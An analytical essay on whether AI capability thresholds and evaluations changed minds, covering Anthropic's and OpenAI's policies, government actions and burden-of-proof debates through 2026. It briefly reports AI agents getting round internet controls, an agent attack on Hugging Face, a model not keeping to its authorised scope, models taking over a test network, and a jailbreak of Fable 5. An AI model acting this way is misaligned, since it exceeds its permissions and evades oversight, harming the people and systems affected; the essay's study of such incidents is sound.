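In 2023, supporters of threshold policies predicted that people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it would accept the same response once a model developed a dangerous capability. This prediction can now be checked, because since May 2025 several models have reached a developer's threshold or come so close that the developer could not rule it out.

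### Anthropic's first crossing

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, but its policy required them for any model that it could not show to be well below the threshold. It had been able to show this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not for Opus 4. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, so the decision gave outsiders no new demonstration of danger.

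The safeguards included programs called classifiers, which read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block help with a narrow class of weapons tasks. They target long chains of instructions, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them at that speed would take a long time, which should give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

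Anthropic had planned to add safeguards when its own models reached a threshold, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. When it published the third version of its policy in February 2026, the company wrote that using thresholds to create more consensus "did not play out in practice", though it had had some effect (Anthropic, 2026). Models had clearly approached the thresholds, but Anthropic often could not tell whether they had passed them, because the science of evaluation was not good enough to give "dispositive answers". In biology, its main example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial with novices also left the question open, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

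Anthropic also blamed the political climate, which had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the requirements of its own later safety levels, some of which no single company could probably meet. It cited a report in which RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

### The grey zone

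Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, calls the range between the two arguments the grey zone. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine one line that models would cross early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. A careful company may have to stop calling its models safe years before it can convince a government that they are dangerous.

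A rough calculation shows how wide the zone can be. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once it sees a 10% chance that a model gives novices serious help, and a government acts only at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase in the odds, from 1:9 to 9:1. A positive result from a trial with an 80% chance of detecting real help and a 5% chance of a false alarm multiplies the odds by 16. One such result raises the estimate from 10% to 64%, and a second, from an independent trial, raises it to 97%. Since stronger models appeared before even one laboratory trial was complete, the tested model would probably be outdated by the end of two consecutive trials.

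Karnofsky also describes pressure on the people who judged the models. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach the next thresholds, for more dangerous weapons and for automated AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against states then, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing or something close to it. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could have greatly damaged the company, with little public benefit that he could see. He felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think his colleagues judged unreasonably, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

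Outsiders cannot measure such pressure, but it would act like a lower probability of detection. Suppose tests detect an ability 90% of the time when a model has it, but staff explain away one in three of the alarms. The effective detection rate is then 60%. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had the ability should lower that to 9% after a verdict of "not crossed", compared with 2.4% if the process were unbiased. An outsider who suspects such bias therefore has good reason to give the verdict less weight, whatever their view on the larger question.

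Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, accept in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The new policy reduces this incentive by requiring much less of Anthropic after a declaration. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable, and it has moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. This probably makes it easier for Anthropic to give an honest verdict, but the verdict also matters less, because admitting danger is a weaker signal from a company that will proceed in most cases.

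The two sides disagree about how strong a signal a pause would have sent. Karnofsky expects that a unilateral pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its competitors raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred people to tackle the problem together, and that a published report which calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will not have that effect. They also thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, which weakens their objection to dropping the promise.

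Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Opus 4, so the failure of consensus cannot have been his original reason for it. He says he was correcting flaws in the design, and he regards the poor prospects for regulation as already well known.

### What Anthropic gained, and what critics think it lost

Anthropic claims three successes for its old policy, and the evidence for the first is fairly good. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with weapons without a public goal. The work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and the goal gave them a common reason to help. He is unsure whether the work deserved so much effort, and he suspects that the focus on guarding model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security.

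OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic since 2023. Some added classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in rules that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. This agreement is real, but it is about procedure. A company can publish thresholds while believing that no model will reach them for decades, and no law has come close to requiring a pause when a model reaches a threshold. Karnofsky's impression is that policymakers much prefer to require what companies already do.

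The third gain is public reporting. Anthropic explained its new safeguards in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which became the template for the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months. According to Karnofsky, staff who want to loosen a filter are often told they will have to explain the change in the next update. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. Outside review is required only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report, so Williams and Freund conclude that for now the company is judging its own work.

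The blogger thezvi is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining mainly that nothing in the new policy stands between a finished model and its release. Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but in practice each developer would judge its own argument. He doubts that Anthropic's standard for a strong argument would match his, and he trusts some of its competitors less. He also objects that staff now rely on overall impressions because models pass the tests for automated research, a fallback he calls "at best a graceful failure".

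Yet thezvi accepted most of Anthropic's conclusions about the models it had at the time. He agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage, and that the existing protections kept the risk from known biological weapons low. He found parts of the risk report useful, though much of it repeated what Anthropic had already published with each model. He and Anthropic disagree about what the company will do with a more dangerous model, and test results for Opus 4.6 could hardly settle that.

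Even outside measurement can leave it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, as the one for automated research shows. Anthropic's old policy had two such thresholds, the lower one set at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher. The February version kept only the higher one, set at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and Anthropic changed it again in August. METR's October estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace matches the February ratio, but METR used a different baseline, and its plausible range extends well to either side of two. Even with inside access, METR's researchers therefore could not tell from this estimate alone whether the February threshold had been crossed.

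### OpenAI's cyber levels and Anthropic's weapons levels

OpenAI's decisions came faster. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first launch at the High level for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes that classification as a precaution. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

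OpenAI made both decisions under rules it had written, and both changed what the company did. It is less clear whether anyone outside the company acted on them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, officials already have a say in launches, but they may not rely on the levels companies assign to their models. AISI tested Astra before and after its release, as it does with other leading models regardless of the level their developers assign.

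Anthropic's current scheme for chemical and biological weapons has two levels. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. In September it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so existing protections stayed in place. Thezvi reads the policy as requiring those protections for essentially all new models, which would make reaching CB-1 unremarkable. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 doesn't require anyone else to act, and neither finding seems to have led a government to do so.

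The American government did act against two of Anthropic's models that summer, but for another reason. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said it had seen the method find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

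Before the launch, testers inside and outside the company, including the American government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of cyber task. If Anthropic's account is right, the government gave one narrow demonstration more weight than all of that testing. Officials may have had better information than they shared. Capability tests may also have contributed indirectly, because a working jailbreak matters more when the model is very capable. But the developer and the government had seen much of the same testing and drew opposite conclusions, so the order is not an example of a threshold producing agreement.

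### What changed between July and December 2026

The attitudes of companies and politicians shifted a great deal in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main steps and the reason given for each in company statements, official statements or press reports.

| Date | What happened | Reason given or apparent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra | It could not rule out the Critical level |
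| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | Its own models' breaches |
| 12 September | Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress | AI systems' growing role in building their successors |
| 25 September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round internet controls |
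| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope |
| 29 September | Six companies signed an accord at the White House | Rogue behaviour, to judge by the controls agreed later |
| November | House Democrats asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours | Incidents |
| December | Members of Congress had three serious bills to consider | Incidents and forecasts, with evaluations as the remedy |

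Evaluations led to two of the companies' decisions, the August pause on Astra and the shelving of its successor. The shelving is a rare case of a propensity test stopping a product. In both cases the tests convinced the company that ran them, an effect Anthropic also claims for its own policy. The shelving came after two months of public trouble over agents that exceeded their limits, so OpenAI may have taken a bad result more seriously than it would have in the spring.

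Amodei wrote in his essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, was starting to happen across the industry. His claim rests partly on what companies could see in their own work and partly on a forecast of where self-improvement leads. Anthropic had not declared a threshold crossing that would support it.

The White House accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories agreed on the first deadlines in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have board committees review compliance by the end of January. They are also to set up controls so that models "do not access digital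 or technical systems in unexpected ways". That phrase fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, and no capability threshold measures such behaviour. The government task force that oversees the accord began by telling the companies to report rogue behaviour, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

Congress has also focused on incidents. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes a request for reports within 48 hours on misalignment and safety incidents. A new cross-party House caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its members also intend to help write bills.

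The bills are mostly about evaluations. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a testing regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. That last power is meant for a predicted danger, since no model has yet improved itself out of control. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to begin. Anthropic's own draft, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would have outside evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours. A federal judge could then halt a model if the government showed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a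 biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Congress had passed none of these by early December.

Incidents therefore seem to have created much of the demand for action, while the people who had spent years on evaluations supplied the content. None of the summer's incidents involved biology, but it makes sense that Anthropic's draft includes biological weapons given the threat models that evaluators had been working on since 2023.

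AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) gives more weight to the speed of progress and to unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models than to forecasts of catastrophe. Forecasts alone probably did not cause Congress's increased interest, because the two that AP quotes were made long before it. Elon Musk warned of the destruction of civilisation in 2023, and Amodei estimated in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly".

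Opinion also changed for reasons that had little to do with tests or incidents. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs. A scandal over the ties to China of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also made lawmakers more willing to distrust technology executives. A study of what changed opinion would need more than the dates of these events to separate their effects from those of the Hugging Face attack.

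There is one good example of officials responding quickly to an ability that had not yet hurt anybody. In early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. The White House and the companies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But both sides accepted that the discoveries were real and disagreed only about urgency. Specialists can check a cryptographic result for themselves, unlike a company's judgement that its model is near a threshold, and better encryption requires no sacrifice from the model's developer.

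### People who did not move

In October 2026, after the incidents, the pauses and the accord, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mainly for policymakers. They wrote that talk of extinction probabilities was driving policy to an unprecedented degree. They also argued that such talk harms a broader idea of safety, and promised an essay in favour of a "big tent" movement.

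Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Neither a crossed threshold nor a break-in at a software company gives a probability of extinction. The incidents do give forecasters a few observed cases of small losses of control, which they lacked in 2024. With more cases, somebody might estimate how often agents exceed their authority and how much damage they do. Using those estimates to calculate a probability of extinction would still require a theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor say there is none.

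Another panel of forecasters still put artificial general intelligence decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of experts and skilled generalists that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive, the experts' median date was 2050 and the generalists' was 2047. The definition was demanding, because a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. By the time of the survey, OpenAI had released its first High model and Claude Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated network attack. The institute thinks benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The survey closed before the July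 incidents, so it cannot show how the panel reacted to them, and its arrival dates do not measure the likelihood of harm.

President Trump still prefers that companies police themselves rather than follow binding rules, and he can veto whatever Congress passes. His administration has nevertheless suspended two models, set up a task force and negotiated deadlines. The companies and the administration have thus found some measures they can both accept without agreeing on how dangerous the models are. This is close to what supporters of thresholds hoped for, except that no one had agreed beforehand on a test result that would trigger these measures.

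### How to tell whether evaluations changed anyone's mind

Biology and cybersecurity offer a rough comparison. In biology, developers have treated models as near or over a threshold since May 2025, and no known attack has followed. Outsiders have mostly responded by funding more research, such as Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. In cybersecurity, models reached thresholds and incidents also occurred, and the accord, the task force and the requests from Congress followed. The incidents may explain the different response, but so may the tests, which gave much more direct evidence of danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

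AISI's hardest test can help separate the influence of evaluations from that of incidents. When two OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy network, AISI published a clear and alarming result that no incident accompanied. If lawmakers cite it in hearings early in 2027, or insurers and regulators raise their security requirements because of it, an evaluation will have influenced outsiders by itself. If Zero Energy drops out of the discussion and the next surge of activity follows another rogue agent, the case that incidents drive the response will be stronger. The best evidence would probably be in the bills' official findings and the testimony behind them, though politicians may also cite a test to justify a position they already held.

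Researchers could run a cleaner test on individuals. They could ask people for their views on several policies and their estimate of the risk, then randomly assign them to read AISI's account of Zero Energy, METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, or an unrelated text of the same length. With about 250 people in each group, the test would detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation 80% of the time. Researchers should recruit sceptics in particular, because a result that alarms only people who were already alarmed would not support the hope of 2023. They should also ask again some months later, because the effect of a vivid story may fade faster or slower than that of a number.

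The prediction was about people who accept a rule in advance, so the best evidence would come from a public register. Before the next round of tests, named sceptics and worriers would each record which test results would lead them to support a particular safeguard or drop a demand. Evaluators would then publish the results, and anyone could check who kept their commitments. The first entry could be a result that Anthropic or OpenAI expects to reach within a year, such as CB-2, with the sceptics helping to choose the test. If most of the sceptics then supported the safeguard they had named, without an accident in the meantime, the evaluation would have done what its supporters promised.

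## Who must prove what when a test is inconclusive

A public register of commitments would help only when test results are clear. Often they aren't, and people then need a default rule for whether the developer may continue. Letting it continue until someone shows danger leaves the public at risk from a dangerous ability that testing missed, while making it stop until it has shown safety burdens the developer and its customers over what may be a false alarm. Testing can't settle which default to use, because the choice is about who should bear the burden of not knowing.

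### The developer must show that the model is safe

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) put the burden of proof on the developer. They want regulators to require each developer to publish the assumptions that connect its test results to a claim of safety, and to justify them to outside experts. They list ten such assumptions but don't claim the list is complete.

| Models | Assumption | What has to be true | Can a developer justify it? |
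|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Complete threat models | Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for systems acting on their own |
| Existing | Valid proxy tasks | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for systems acting on their own |
| Existing | Adequate elicitation | Evaluators bring out the abilities that matter | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for systems acting on their own |
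| Future | Coverage of new threats | Evaluators have considered the routes open to the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for systems acting on their own |
| Future | Valid proxies for precursors | The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | Much as for existing models |
| Future | Necessary precursors | The dangerous ability cannot arrive without them | Not rigorously |
| Future | Adequate elicitation of precursors | Evaluators bring the precursors out | Much as for existing models |
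| Future | A sufficient gap | Tests can catch the precursor before the danger arrives | No, since nobody can predict the gap's size or even its existence |
| Future | Complete tracking of inputs | Evaluators know everything that will make the next models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Accurate forecasts | Evaluators can turn those inputs into reliable predictions | Not without a track record, which did not exist in 2024 |

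Under their proposal, development would stop if tests showed a high enough probability that a model was dangerous, or that later models would become dangerous before precautions were ready. It would also stop if the developer did not list its assumptions, or if reviewers found its justifications for them inadequate. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions held with very high probability.

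This standard is severe, because reviewers who were 95% sure of each of the ten assumptions, given the others, would be only 60% sure of all ten. To be 95% sure of all ten, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. Since Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that nobody could justify several of the assumptions, the rule would probably have halted work on high-risk systems as soon as it took effect. People who oppose a moratorium would see the rule as equivalent to one.

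The halt also treats tests as worthless when one of their assumptions is doubtful, though the doubt only makes them weaker evidence. Suppose tests would find an ability 90% of the time if their assumptions held and never if they failed, and a person is 80% sure the assumptions hold. The tests then have a 72% chance of finding the ability if the model has it, and a null result lowers a 20% estimate that it does to 6.5%. With no doubt about the assumptions, the estimate would fall to 2.4%. Whether 6.5% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

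The list is useful even to people who reject the halt. Two people who put the detection probability at 90% and 20% could use it to find where they disagree. A trial with planted abilities might bring their estimates closer if they disagree about elicitation, but it would not if they disagree about threat models.

### The state must justify the restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite default, that forecasts of extinction need evidence before anyone acts on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before doing anything. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to help, but reply that governments must still set priorities and that none prepares for an alien invasion.

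Another reason for this default is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless in every use, so a rule that lets doubt alone justify a restriction has no obvious limit. The losses from a restriction are also certain, and the people who bear them, such as companies that build on openly published models, can say what they have lost.

But the people exposed to a dangerous model have not agreed to that either. Someone who lives in a city hit by an engineered epidemic could fairly say that the developer acted on a controversial belief that its model was safe enough. The principle that people are owed a justification does not settle the default until somebody decides whether the release or the restriction needs justifying.

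Narayanan and Kapoor object to such forecasts only in public policy, and allow that they may help companies and other private decision makers. A company that adds protections because it cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, does not restrict anyone's freedom in their sense. The two positions begin to conflict when a law requires every developer to do the same.

### A threshold for action

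Suppose that acting, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release, costs C and prevents a loss L if the model has the dangerous ability. If the probability that it has the ability is p, acting is worthwhile when pL > C, which means when p > C/L. A test can change p, but it can't set the threshold C/L because it doesn't measure C or L.

The two people who both began at 20% saw the same null result but ended at 2.4% and 17% because they disagreed about how good the tests were.

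| Size of the loss | Threshold (C/L) | Person at 2.4% | Person at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times the cost | 2% | Acts | Acts |
| 20 times the cost | 5% | Does not act | Acts |
| 5 times the cost | 20% | Does not act | Does not act |

At a threshold of 2%, they agree on what to do, although their estimates are far apart. They disagree only if the loss is between about 6 and 41 times the cost. At a threshold of 5%, the test made things worse in one respect, because they now disagree, whereas before the test both believed 20% and would have acted.

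People can also agree on what a test shows and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that two people trust the tests equally and both estimate the risk at 2.4%. One thinks the loss would be 100 times the cost of precautions, and so takes them when the risk is above 1%. The other thinks it would be 20 times the cost, and takes them only above 5%. At 2.4%, only the first would take precautions. If an independent second round also found nothing, both estimates would fall to about 0.25%, and both people would go ahead without precautions.

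Measures that cost less relative to the loss they prevent have lower thresholds, so people who cannot agree on a halt may agree on something else. Suppose the loss is 500 units, filters cost 1 and prevent 300 of it, and a halt costs a further 30 and prevents the other 200. Filters are worthwhile above 1/300, or 0.33%, and the halt above 30/200, or 15%. The people at 17% and 2.4% therefore both want the filters, though only the first also wants the halt.

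*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls evaluation "not merely diagnostic but decisional", because organisations release or withdraw systems based on the results. It is therefore important to fix the threshold early. In established risk management, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses the risk. A company that sets the threshold, C/L, after seeing p can choose a value that permits the release.

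### Where the rule breaks down

If the loss is unlimited, the threshold for action, C/L, is zero, so any probability above zero requires action. A null result then can't change the decision, because it lowers the odds without bringing them to zero. The rule may not favour caution either. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. For anyone who thinks that stopping also carries a small chance of an unlimited loss, the expected loss is unlimited either way and the rule gives no answer.

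A very large finite loss causes nearly the same trouble. Suppose the loss is eight billion lives and the delay does as much harm as 8,000 deaths. The threshold is then one in a million. To get below it from 20%, evaluators would need six clean rounds of tests that each detect the ability 90% of the time when it is present and never share a blind spot. Nobody has shown that tests come close to this. Existing evaluations will not persuade someone who reasons this way, and it is better to know that before arguing about scores.

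The other difficulty is that p may be a guess. This matters less when all the defensible guesses fall on the same side of the threshold, because nobody has to settle on one figure. When they fall on both sides, the decision depends on the default. Roughly, Barnett and Thiergart would act on the top of the range, while Narayanan and Kapoor would let the state restrict people only if the bottom of the range justified it.

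This works for a narrow question about an existing model, such as whether it can take over a guarded network, because evaluators can measure how often their tests detect such an ability. It works badly for extinction because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody has a method for determining which guesses are defensible.

### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the first default. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable with a safety margin for abilities that the tests failed to elicit, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get round. The signatory must also report why it found the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold, which resembles a declaration of assumptions. Doubt should therefore count against the model, but signatories choose their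 own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code gives no figure for the margin. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

Anthropic's rules have moved between the two defaults. Its October 2024 policy gave the company a heavier burden of proof but a vaguer standard for meeting it. The policy replaced fixed tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic said fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. The policy also dropped the sixfold buffer, because researchers could not determine how wide a buffer should be.

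In the July 2026 edition, the effect of doubt depends on the danger. The threshold for sabotage by misaligned systems applies once it is "plausible" that they could do irreversible harm, so doubt counts as crossing it. For automated research, doubt mostly counts as not crossing the threshold, because it applies only once Anthropic determines that its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons likely related to automation.

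Doubt also weakens the promise to wait. Anthropic promises to delay a model past the research threshold until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A second promise applies when there is strong evidence that all such competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether either condition holds. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. It would prefer that outside bodies judge every developer's safety arguments. In effect, it accepts the first default for the industry but declines to apply it alone.

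In September 2026, after its summer of incidents, OpenAI moved towards the first default for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the procedure:

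- A colleague outside the authorship of the safety case writes a dissent that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to answer.
- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

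The last two rules call for a pause when there is doubt, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also don't cover the use of models inside and outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further and describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

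Critics think the default is still to go ahead with training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who says OpenAI assumes its training must proceed and tries to keep incidents few. Heelan thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, however hard that is. Thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily afford the damage and paid for it, but not if the damage could be unlimited. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its protections, which would put the burden of proof on OpenAI.

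On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed that the industry follow such a rule. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model. The plan relies partly on perplexity to locate the thresholds, but OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, and without an enforcer, each developer would decide for itself whether it had met the burden of proof.

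### Access is not evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed up to the outside audits in the White House accord and have also pledged to admit evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure the results are useful. The title's distinction between access and evidence is sound. Access lets evaluators run better tests, but a null result is only as strong as the tests they ran, no matter how long they stayed.

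Evaluators are cautious about what their tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as systems grow more complex, especially when many agents interact. NPR also found that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest.

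Without access, though, some tests have almost no chance of success. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about timing holds regardless.

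Outside evaluators could accept the same burden that Barnett and Thiergart would place on developers. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Evaluators could answer those questions in their reports, list their assumptions, and estimate the detection probability, so that readers could apply their own thresholds.

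An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but it will not show whether those tests could have detected a dangerous capability unless the auditors also examine the assumptions behind them.
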